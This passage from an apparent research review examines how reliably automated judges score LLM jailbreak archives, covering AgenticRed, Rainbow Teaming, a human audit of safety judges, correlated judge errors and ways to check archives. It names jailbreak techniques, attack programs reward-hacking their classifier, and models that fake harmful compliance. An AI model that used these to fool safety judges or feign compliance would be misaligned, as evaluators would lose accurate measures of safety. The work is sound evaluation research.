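According to the appendix on the study, the researchers drew the pairs at random from their results, but it doesn't specify which targets, generations or programs they came from. The sample can't have come just from the best programs on the three main targets. Those programs' ASRs average 98%, so 200 random pairs would have included about four failures, but the sample had 49. The other failures must have come from weaker programs, harder targets or unsuccessful attempts during a run, unless the researchers deliberately added some.

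The mix of accepted and rejected responses affects specificity much more than precision. Suppose the classifier accepts 960 of 1,000 responses, and its yeses and noes are each right as often as in the study. About 83 of the accepted responses would be false positives, and about 32 of the 40 rejected ones would be real failures. Precision would still be 91%, but the classifier would reject only 32 of the 115 real failures, a specificity of 28%. The published 75% therefore applies to the study's sample and would change with the mix.

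Pooling the pairs could also hide a decline in precision over the generations, which reward hacking would be expected to cause. Suppose that 76 of the accepted responses came from early programs and 75 from late ones. If people confirmed 74 of the early ones and 64 of the late ones, precision would have fallen from 97% to 85%, but the pooled figure would still be 91%. StrongREJECT scores on the unused requests also rose over the generations, which is some reassurance. A sharper test would have people judge equal numbers of accepted responses from the first and last generations.

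Proprietary targets also need their own check. The program made about 20 times as many queries per success against Claude Sonnet 3.5 as against DeepSeek R1, and its successes against the two models may not be equally reliable.

### Rewarding distance between prompts

Most of the search rewarded only success, and the attacks against Llama 2 7B became more alike as the ASR rose. The first version of the paper describes two attempts to prevent this, both using self-BLEU, the measure of shared wording that Samvelyan and colleagues applied to Rainbow Teaming. Adding a diversity score to the ASR produced programs only marginally more successful than the starting ones. In such a sum, a program with an ASR of 30% and a diversity of 0.9 scores higher than one with 60% and 0.5. Rejecting programs below a minimum diversity kept the prompts varied but brought only a small gain in ASR. Against Llama 3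 8B, a less guarded target, the researchers saw no trade-off between diversity and ASR.

A separate diversity run rewards distance between successful prompts in embedding space, so rewording an attack brings little reward. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) had already used embeddings this way, giving an attacker more reward for prompts less similar in meaning to its earlier ones. Similarity here is the cosine between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

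According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), measuring novelty by average similarity to all past prompts lets an attacker keep repeating an outlier. Suppose an odd prompt has a similarity of 0.05 to each of 1,000 earlier prompts. After 50 copies of it, the average similarity for the next copy is (1,000 × 0.05 + 50 × 1) / 1,050, or about 0.10. A new prompt with a similarity of 0.30 to the others would score as less novel. *DiveR-CT* therefore compares each prompt only with its nearest neighbours. Against its ten nearest, the repeated prompt would have an average similarity of 1.

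In AgenticRed's diversity run, the classifier decides which prompts are successful. If it wrongly accepts an unusual prompt, that prompt counts as a success and also adds to the measured distance, even when the distance measure is good. False positives could therefore be more common in this run than in the main search. The human study can't show whether they are, because none of its pairs is identified as coming from the diversity run.

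Measuring diversity by distance can treat one trick applied to several crimes as several attacks, as can the count of distinct attacks for Stable-GFlowNet. One of the measures in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) could address this problem. It subtracts the embedding of the original prompt from that of the successful attack, then measures how widely these differences spread. If an attacker makes the same change to every request, the differences should be similar and the diversity score low.

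### The same techniques again

Yuan and colleagues embedded the code of each program and found high similarity across all generations. They interpret this as possible mode collapse, meaning that GPT-5 kept returning to similar solutions, although programs evolved against Llama 2 and Llama 3 formed separate groups. This evidence is rough because the embedding model by default processes only about the first 256 tokens of a text. Unless the researchers split up the programs, they were mostly comparing opening comments and settings.

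The paper gives five example attacks against proprietary models. Their formats and labels vary, with labels such as "output protocol" and "evaluation harness", but all five share one central technique, which is to dictate how the target's reply must begin. A high ASR on many different requests is therefore evidence that a technique works widely, but it provides little evidence of how many different weaknesses the search has found.

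Attacks that share a technique could also cause the same classifier error. For example, the classifier might count a reply as a success because it opens with a promise to comply, even if the rest offers nothing useful. The existing labels are enough to check this. If most of the 13 false positives begin that way, and the 138 confirmed successes do so less often, the classifier probably has a weakness that the programs have come to exploit.

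## An audit with 6,642 human labels

The largest human check of safety judges appears to be *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues published in March 2026. Two of the five attack methods they tested let a judge choose or guide the results, as archive searches do, and one makes up to 10,000 tries per request. The labels cover only responses that a judge had marked as harmful, which is the kind an archive keeps. However, none of the five methods is a quality-diversity search, so the figures don't measure the precision of any archive.

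### Five attacks and one filter

The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and used them to attack four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

| Attack | What it does | Role of a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the unchanged request repeatedly | None |
| GCG | Optimises a suffix so that the target is likely to start by agreeing | None |
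| PAIR | Has a second model revise the request after each attempt | Unclear |
| Best-of-N | Makes many small random changes to the request | Picks the response to keep |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Works like GCG but also optimises a judge's score | Guides the optimisation |

PAIR's role is unclear because the paper describes it in one passage as using feedback from a safety judge and in another as independent of such feedback.

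The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, a small model trained to imitate the rubric's scores, then rated every output from 0 to 1. People labelled only outputs that scored above 0.5, because most attempts end in a refusal and labelling those would have used up the budget while revealing few disagreements.

The labellers saw the original request and the response, and rated the response on a five-point scale. Level 1 is an open refusal, and level 2 is an indirect one, in which the model seems to engage but avoids helping. Level 3 is partial help with significant caveats, level 4 is compliance with reservations, and level 5 is full compliance. The researchers counted responses at level 3 and above as harmful.

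The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people through the company Labelbox to label the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 labelling assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful. With only 90 checks, the true figure could be from about 88% to 98%.

### Why the harmful share must be 22%

The paper's figures are inconsistent. One passage gives the total as 6,442, but the abstract says 6,642, which is also the sum of the two batches. More importantly, the paper reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages don't match the counts, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642.

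The paper also reports that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5, so levels 3 to 5 together can hold at most 60% of them. The harmful share therefore cannot be 78%, and the percentages must have been swapped.

StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was thus only 22%, which can be consistent with its better results in earlier tests. When Souly and colleagues tested the fine-tuned version on 1,361 labelled responses in 2024, it slightly understated harm on average and gave harmless responses a mean score of just 0.035. But if 1% of an attack's responses were harmful and StrongREJECT caught all of them, wrongly flagging 3.5% of the rest would reduce its precision to 22%. The same base-rate effect gave a judge with 97% accuracy a precision of 38% in the earlier invented example.

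Human checks of evolved attacks gave much better figures. GPT-4 agreed with a person on 81% of Rainbow Teaming's responses, and AgenticRed's classifier reached a precision of 0.91. In both samples, people judged at least 70% of the responses harmful. The audit's 22% is a reason for caution when attacks rarely succeed, but it shouldn't be applied to every archive.

### Is it really a coin flip?

The title refers to four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier that AgenticRed used. The researchers tested them on 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pair of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on direct prompting of Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on direct prompting of Gemma 3 27B.

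A different cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have helped much. The researchers also calculated the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, and a judge that guessed at random would get 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Reward hacking would explain why GCG-REINFORCE, which optimised a judge's score, had the lowest AUROC, but this is one judge on one target. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, the standard error would be about 0.06.

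The filter makes these judges look worse than they would on all of an attack's output. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, including 800 plain refusals and 100 harmless responses that look harmful. Suppose also that a judge recognises every refusal, catches 90 of the 100 harmful responses, and is fooled by 80 of the 100 misleading ones. Removing the refusals changes its accuracy dramatically:

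| | All responses | Judge correct | Without refusals | Judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Misleading but harmless | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Plain refusals | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 91% | | 55% |

The judge's precision is 53% in both cases, because it flags the same 170 responses and 90 of them are harmful. An archive doesn't contain the refusals that its judge recognised, so a reader can't treat the judge's skill at spotting refusals as evidence that the archived responses are harmful. The audit's filtered sample is therefore an unfair test of judges in general but a relevant test of judges used in a search.

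A test without such a filter gave much higher accuracy. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used 100 responses from the *JailbreakBench* data, half of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier got 83% right and Llama Guard 3 got 92%, although some judges may have trained on similar data. Both samples were balanced, so the proportion of harmful responses can't explain the gap. The audit's harmless responses were harder to classify because StrongREJECT had already wrongly rated each one as harmful. The audit also used different attacks and target models.

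Another deliberately difficult sample produced results in between. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two people audit 240 responses, oversampling cases where automatic judges disagreed. The raters called 108 responses ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 78% of the time and Llama Guard 77%. Excluding those 108 responses made the task easier, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* included partial compliance and counted it as harmful.

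Accuracy near 50% also doesn't mean the verdicts were random. A judge whose verdicts matched StrongREJECT's on every response would label the whole balanced sample harmful and score exactly 50%, even though its verdicts would be repeatable.

### Multiplying the success rate by precision

When an attack gets many tries at a request, researchers usually count the request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the resulting attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack. In one setting, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. For example, a hypothetical attack with an ASR of 90% and a precision of 15% would drop to 13.5%, while one with an ASR of 40% and a precision of 50% would drop only to 20%.

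Best-of-N is vulnerable because each of its up to 10,000 tries is another chance for a false positive.

A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of evaluator matters when each request is tried many times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. They scored the responses with keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and with a Qwen3 model using the StrongREJECT criteria. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under both methods. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under Qwen3. Some responses were incoherent or off topic, but the researchers also note that repeated sampling can reveal unsafe behaviour that a single refusal hides. The 50% may therefore include both real failures and judging errors.

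Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends the same correction. It works by removing false positives:

ASR × precision = (flagged responses / all responses) × (true positives / flagged responses) = true positives / all responses.

The result leaves out real successes that the judge missed, so it equals the true success rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity. In the earlier example of 100 labelled responses, the judge's 54% becomes 36%. Dividing that by the sensitivity of 90% gives 40%, which matches the human figure.

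Gao's tests of judges on 596 labelled responses from HarmBench show that the omission matters when sensitivity is low. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity of 0.974. If 40% of responses were harmful, it would label 47% as harmful, and multiplying by precision would reduce this to 39%. Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to act as a judge, had a precision of 0.940 but a sensitivity of only 0.174. It would label 7% as harmful, and multiplying by precision would barely change that figure.

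Multiplying by precision can also underrate an attack that produces many flagged responses for the same request. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71% with five and 92% with ten. The audit's researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the responses all share a trait that causes false positives. An archive with one elite per cell keeps only one response per cell, so the correction is appropriate there.

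### Optimisation without more harm

In the audit, people found the responses roughly equally harmful throughout optimisation, and the judges' scores and accuracy did not rise steadily. An attack that improves over time should produce more harmful responses, and these clearer cases should be easier to judge.

This result covers only responses that scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT, a filter that removed most refusals at every stage. Optimisation may still have increased the number of responses that passed the filter. The researchers suggest that these attacks mainly make a model less likely to refuse, without making its content more harmful once it complies.

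In an archive search, early rounds would therefore be useful for finding prompts the target doesn't refuse. Later rounds would select among compliant responses based on small score differences that may have little to do with harm. The top-scoring stories in the QDAIF study followed this pattern, but it is unknown whether attack archives do.

### Apologies, stories and missing refusals

A judge can agree with people on a test set without having learned to recognise harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a test set in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology. A judge that only detected apologies would do well on it, but would misjudge harmful responses that apologise and safe ones that don't.

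To test whether real judges rely on such cues, they put an apology in front of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked each judge which version was safer. A judge that based its verdict only on the content should have called a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by 97 percentage points, while Command R, a Cohere model, preferred the original by 49. The effect was smaller when judges compared responses from two different models, where adding apologies to one model's responses changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points.

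This bias mostly makes judges miss harm. A pairwise judge choosing the more dangerous response might reject a working attack because the target apologised before complying. But the bias can also help a false positive win a cell, since a harmless response without an apology can look more dangerous than one with an apology.

Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains no listed refusal phrase. In the experiments by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had an average ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% under Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT criteria, the lowest. The researchers read 50 final responses from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Language-model judges make finer distinctions than a list of phrases, but a fine-tuned classifier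 in the same study still gave the translation attack an ASR of 62.7%.

Souly and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2024. An earlier paper had claimed that translation into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. On their labelled responses, keyword matching overstated harm by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1.

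They also found that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to make models less capable, which helps explain why so many compliant responses were useless. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training that complied without them, and to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that produced the fewest refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower the quality of the answers. A search that rewards compliance can therefore lead the target to give worse answers, and a judge that can't detect bad answers will accept them.

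Style can affect judges in different directions. Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite their 100 responses as stories, and a human annotator who labelled the stories agreed with all the original labels. The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses (36%) after the rewrite, up from 6 (12%). Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 9 of the 50 harmless responses, up from 6, though three extra errors could be chance. If Llama Guard does tend to overrate the harm in stories, its false positives would be likely to collect in role-play cells.

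### Judges that are wrong together

The audit's judges often made the same mistakes. In a balanced set, the researchers found 971 responses that at most one of the four judges got right. If this was the same set of 2,746, those responses made up 35% of it. If the judges' errors were independent and each judge was right 55% of the time, the expected share would be about 24%.

They also tested each judge on responses selected by how many of the other three judges got them wrong. When exactly one of the other three was right, the judge's accuracy was between 34% and 45%. When none was right, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the other judges' failures would not have affected a judge's accuracy.

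Wrong human labels could account for some of this overlap. If a labeller makes a mistake and all four judges get the response right, all four appear to be wrong. If 5% of the labels in the balanced set were incorrect, that would be about 137 labels. Many of them would be among the 971, but they would be too few to explain most of the overlap.

Unanimity is therefore a poor sign of correctness, since the judges agreed on the requests mentioned earlier and were wrong. The researchers identified those requests with a concordance score, which is 1 when all the judges agree, 0.19 when they split three to one and 0 when they split evenly. Averaging the judges' scores for Llama 3.1 8B also did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings.

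Studies outside safety have measured how much independent information a panel contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per question. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

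independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, where independence would have predicted almost 100%.

The best single model matched or beat the whole panel on all three datasets, but identifying that model required human labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss, with ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

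Choosing judges for their known weaknesses may work better than adding more judges. The best jury that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested had only three members, selected partly because two of them favoured opposite positions in a comparison. Opposite biases can cancel out, but the bias towards apologies remained.

The audit's researchers instead propose using requests that are easier to judge. By keeping the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, they raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain probably reflects the winner's curse. Using only those requests would also exclude the harms that are hardest to judge, which an archive search has to cover.

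### Compliance or correctness

The labellers in the audit assessed whether the model had complied, not whether its answer was correct. Malicious code that wouldn't run still counted as harmful if the model had tried to meet the request. Requiring working content would probably have lowered both the number of responses labelled harmful (1,437) and StrongREJECT's precision (22%).

Both standards are reasonable, but for different purposes. A developer who wants to know whether safety training has failed should count any compliance, since a target that responds with wrong details has still failed to refuse. Estimating how much an attacker would gain requires checking that the content is correct. StrongREJECT's rubric comes closer to the second standard because it scores how specific and convincing a response is, but a response with made-up details can still score well on both.

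In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested judges on such inventions. They told more than 80 models to write answers that sounded harmful but contained deliberate flaws, and excluded cases where a model refused. One answer describes how to make two chemicals that don't exist. The fakes fooled all the judges, including the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT with GPT-5 mini, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attributed to its tendency to flag very little.

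A fake answer would count as a true positive if people labelled it for apparent compliance, and as a false positive if they labelled it for correctness. Human raters can catch fake answers only if they have the expertise to check the details. The researchers could detect the deception with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and so require access to its internals.

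Checking correctness is laborious even for large evaluations. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, validated their evaluator on 600 human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. Their labellers required specific, actionable details but did not check their accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite recent evidence that jailbreaks do not reduce the capability of stronger models. If so, honest compliance from these models would be more dangerous, but the models would also be better at faking compliance.

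How often this matters in practice depends on the target. The judges in the experiment read fakes that models had been told to write, so the experiment measured what models can do. In a separate test, the researchers let models choose between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and pretending to comply. Some often chose to pretend, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Neither model size nor training method reliably predicted which models would pretend. The same search could therefore fill its archive with fakes against a model that often pretends and find hardly any against another.

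## How to check an archive

More computation can remove lucky results from an archive, but people are needed to find the errors that all judges share. Many archives are small enough for people to read in full. Rainbow Teaming's safety archive has 100 elites, so three raters spending five minutes each on every elite would need 25 hours in total. The automatic checks below are still worth running first because they remove prompts that would waste the raters' time.

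### Scoring the elites again

To find elites that scored well by chance, a program sends each elite prompt to the target again and has the judge rate the new responses. With 20 responses for each of 100 elites, this takes 2,000 target calls and 2,000 judge calls. A full Rainbow Teaming run generates about 64,000 prompts, so the check adds little computation.

For the same number of judge calls, judging more responses to a prompt gives a more precise estimate of their average harmfulness than judging fewer responses repeatedly. Suppose the harmfulness of a prompt's responses has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.10. Judging 20 responses once each gives an average with a standard error of 0.05, while judging four responses five times each gives a standard error of about 0.10.

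A team should report the share of fresh responses that succeed. If one success in 20 responses were enough to pass, a prompt that works 5% of the time would pass 64% of the time. Luck can also inflate the average if the team drops the elites that did badly and averages the same scores for the rest. The team should use one batch of responses to choose which elites to keep and another to calculate the published figure. Even then, the judge will repeat any systematic errors.

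### Judges outside the search

A held-out judge from another model family can catch some of the first judge's errors, but it requires one more call per response. Suppose the first judge accepted 100 elites, of which 60 really work, and the held-out judge recognises 54 of those 60. If it also accepts eight of the 40 false positives, it reports a success rate of 62%, close to the true 60%. If it shares more of the first judge's errors and accepts 20, it reports 74%. A large drop from the first judge's figure therefore suggests that the archive contains many false positives, but a small drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because judges often make the same mistakes, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found.

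With several held-out judges, a few objections may be more informative than a majority vote. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 judges assessed whether outputs were valid. A majority vote reduced the worst error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting any output that at least four judges objected to reduced it to 2.8%. The same rule could remove doubtful elites from an archive, but it would also remove some real successes, and choosing the number of objections requires human labels.

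A judge is held out only if nothing in the search responds to its verdicts. AgenticRed's programs openly failed this condition because they could query the classifier that later measured them. A team can also break it by accident if it runs ten searches with different settings and publishes the one that the held-out judge rates highest, because that choice also selects for the judge's errors.

Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, partly separate the two roles. Their method searches for behaviours such as sycophancy and blackmail in conversations of up to 12 turns. It keeps only the four most promising conversations at each turn, so it is not a quality-diversity search. The conversations can be ranked by Claude Opus 4.8 or by a value probe, a linear formula that predicts later judge scores from the target's internal activity. After the search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores every turn of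 every conversation, and the highest score is the result.

| What chose the conversations to continue | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Value probe (the "max" version) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The ranking judge is never given the final scores, but the two are not fully separate. The probes were trained on a judge's scores, and the paper describes only one judge that scores finished conversations, so the probes may well have learned that judge's blind spots. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the attacker's side of each conversation, and Opus 4.8 comes from the same company. The researchers report no human ratings that would show how much this matters.

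Taking the highest of 96 scores also brings back the winner's curse. If all 96 turns were equally good and the judge's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.10, the top score would be about 0.25 too high on average. This bias affects every row of the table, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than the scores themselves. Judging the top turn again with a model from another company would remove most of the bias and test for shared blind spots.

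Jao and Lampinen also list checks that need no human labels. One removes the target's replies and has the judge score the rest, which should get the lowest score. Another replaces the name of the behaviour and the attacker's instructions with neutral placeholders, to see whether the scores change. Both would suit a judge like T-MAP's, which reads the prompt and the cell's labels. If it still gives a harmful score when there is no response, it is scoring the request.

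### Changing the judge during the search

A team can label some elites partway through the search, retrain the judge on its false positives and continue. Retraining can fail, as it did for most of the digit classifiers of 2014. The team also needs a second set of labels to measure the new judge's precision, because it can't use the elites it retrained on.

Replacing the judge is simpler, but the program then has to score every elite again. Otherwise, an elite that got 0.99 from the old judge will keep its cell even when better prompts get 0.90 from the new one. Rescoring takes one call to the judge per elite if the program stored the responses.

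Suppose 40 of 100 elites are false positives, and the new judge accepts ten of them. Switching to the new judge removes the other 30, but both judges wrongly accept the remaining ten, and the search will now generate new candidates from them. Alternating between two judges also favours errors they share, so a team that does this still needs human labels at the end.

### What the judge's instructions change

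A judge's verdict on a rule can also change when other rules are presented with it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judge models on 500 scenarios, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's model spec, a document on how its models should behave. They presented the rules one at a time and all together, then compared the results. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

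The verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost always towards leniency. The two procedures gave conflicting overall verdicts in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules, rising to 40–80% with 57.

The more lenient verdicts may be correct. The one-at-a-time procedure reports a violation if any single call does, so its chance of a false positive grows with the number of calls. If each call independently had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 57 calls would produce at least one false positive 44% of the time. The study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it measured consistency rather than accuracy.

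Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Retraining a judge and rewriting the rules both helped. The simplest precaution is to give the steering judge and the held-out judge the same rules in the same format. If one judge is given a single question and the other a long policy, the gap between their figures may come from that difference rather than from reward hacking.

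According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google's October 2026 advice on auditing judges is to score the same output several times, compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and give each judge a single criterion. Google also recommends running at least two models and watching for disagreement between them, which can reveal a problem without immediate human review.

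Correcting for chance agreement matters most for archives, where a judge that accepts everything can agree with people most of the time and still have a kappa of zero. Using a separate judge for each criterion should keep a menacing tone from raising the score for practical detail, though Liao and colleagues' results suggest that splitting up the questions may make the overall verdict stricter.

### How many labels to collect

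When people confirm 70 of 100 randomly chosen elites from a large archive, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.09,

or 9 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. In a small archive, the margin shrinks faster, because the sample covers much of what there is to know.

| Elites labelled | Margin, archive of 10,000 | Margin, archive of 100 |
|---|---|---|
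| 40 | 14 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 13 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 0 |
| 400 | 4 points | – |

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests using 30 to 50 human-rated examples to align a judge. That is enough to notice serious faults but not to report a precise success rate.

Sampling by risk category guarantees that people read some elites from each category. Suppose an archive has ten categories of equal size, and that 95% of elites work in five of them and 45% in the other five. Taking ten elites from each category reduces the overall margin only from 9 points to about 7.5. The estimate for each category is rough. If seven of a category's ten elites are confirmed, the margin is about 28 points. Reducing it to 10 points in every category would take about 80 labels each, or 800 in total.

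Sampling by cell matters when cells hold different numbers of prompts, as they do in RainbowPlus. Suppose 20 easy cells hold 400 prompts each, of which 90% work, and 80 hard cells hold 25 each, of which 40% work. A prompt picked at random from the whole collection works 80% of the time. Picking a random cell first and then a prompt from it lowers the rate to 50%, which better reflects how well the search covered the grid. The two rates are the same when each cell holds one elite.

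None of these margins accounts for variation between runs of the search. Elites that descend from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 of them provide less information about the method than 100 unrelated attacks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem with comments on scientific papers by resampling whole papers instead of single comments. For an archive, one can similarly resample whole families of prompts, although repeating the search is more convincing.

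The raters should also see some responses that the judge rejected. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, separately audited the judge that built its dataset and the one that produced its results, each on equal numbers of judged successes and failures. Agreement was 94% for the first and 98% for the second. Every disagreement was a false positive, so precision was only about 88% and 96%. Agreement alone would have understated the error rate among judged successes by half.

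### Correcting the reported rate

If labelling the archive itself is impractical, a team can try to correct the judge's figure with error rates measured elsewhere. Rearranging the earlier formula for the rate a judge reports gives

true share = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

AgenticRed's human check found a sensitivity of 0.932 and a specificity of 0.75. For a reported success rate of 96%, the correction gives

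(0.96 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.932 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.71 / 0.682 = 104%.

As with Rainbow Teaming's headline figures, the result is impossible, so these error rates can't describe the responses behind the 96%.

The error rates probably changed because the mix of responses did. In the earlier example where the classifier accepted 960 of 1,000 responses, its specificity was 28% and its sensitivity 99%. With those rates, the formula gives about 89%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets impossible negative results to zero. Reducing 104% to 100% in the same way would hide evidence that the error rates don't apply.

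A plausible result can be wrong for the same reason. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new set of outputs if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is actually positive. This condition fails if responses are selected by the judge's verdict, or if the judge is less accurate on one target than on another. Fiedler (2026) studied the second case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using models that answered exam questions. When the judge's error rates were taken from one model, a comparison on biology questions favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

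Fiedler recommends checking the correction's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each model. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On the biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A small denominator magnifies mistakes in the error rates. If half the responses are harmful and the specificity is wrong by 5 points, the corrected figure is off by about 4 points when the denominator is 0.68, but by about 12 when it is 0.2.

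The correction may not reduce the human labeling needed, even when its assumptions hold. Suppose AgenticRed's 200 labels had come at random from one very large archive. The share that people confirmed, 74%, would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Using the same labels to estimate the classifier's error rates and correct its results for the whole archive would give about the same margin.

PPI++, a method that did better in most of Fiedler's simulations, combines the two sources. It starts from the human figure and adjusts it by how far the labelled sample differs from the archive in the judge's eyes:

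human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the archive − judge's share in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match human labels, and would be about 0.7 here. If the classifier accepted 80% of the whole archive and 75.5% of the sample, the estimate would be 74% + 0.7 × 4.5, or about 77%. The margin would fall to about 4 points, as if the team had nearly twice as many labels. The labels have to come from the archive being checked. The judge that steered the search would not help if it accepted every elite, because it would have accepted 100% of both the archive and the sample.

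### Counting variety with the cell labels hidden

Raters can check an archive's variety by assigning the descriptors themselves. They should read the elites in random order without seeing the cell labels, because a rater who knows that a prompt is supposed to be role play will tend to see role play in it. The list of descriptors they choose from should include "none of these".

1. Raters decide whether each elite's fresh responses are harmful.
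2. Other raters give each prompt a risk category and an attack style.
3. The team moves each confirmed success to the cell the raters chose and counts the filled cells.
4. It merges successes that rely on the same technique and counts what remains.

The invented archive below has nine cells. All are full, and the judge accepted every elite. The letters stand for techniques.

| Cell label | Raters' label | Works? | Technique |
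|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, role play | Same | Yes | A |
| Fraud, misspellings | Fraud, role play | Yes | A |
| Fraud, authority | Same | Yes | B |
| Self-harm, role play | Same | No | – |
| Self-harm, misspellings | Same | Yes | C |
| Self-harm, authority | Fraud, authority | Yes | B |
| Violence, role play | Same | Yes | A |
| Violence, misspellings | Same | No | – |
| Violence, authority | Same | Yes | B |

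The search reports 100% success and 100% coverage. People confirm seven successes (78%), but two of these belong in cells that already hold a success, so only five cells are filled (56%). Those five cells contain three techniques. The filled cells show which kinds of harm the target can be led into, while the number of techniques is closer to the number of weaknesses a developer has to fix.

Merging successful attacks that use the same technique is the hardest step to do consistently. A hundred successes form 4,950 pairs, too many to compare by hand, so a program can first group prompts by similar wording or meaning for people to read. It will fail to group some prompts that use the same technique in very different words. A more direct test is to train the target to refuse a few attacks from one group and then try the rest of that group. If those stop working too, they probably exploited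 the same weakness, although the training may have made the target refuse more prompts of every kind.

### What human raters miss

Raters need a written definition of success before they start. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their criteria for success from earlier datasets, classifiers or judge prompts without stating what they were. It also compared eight evaluators on the same outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cut-off could change the attack success rate (ASR) and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that without a clear criterion it makes no sense to ask how accurate a judge is.

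A definition will not settle every case. In another scenario from Liao and colleagues, an assistant urged someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. Raters could disagree about whether this encouraged a crime or reduced the danger.

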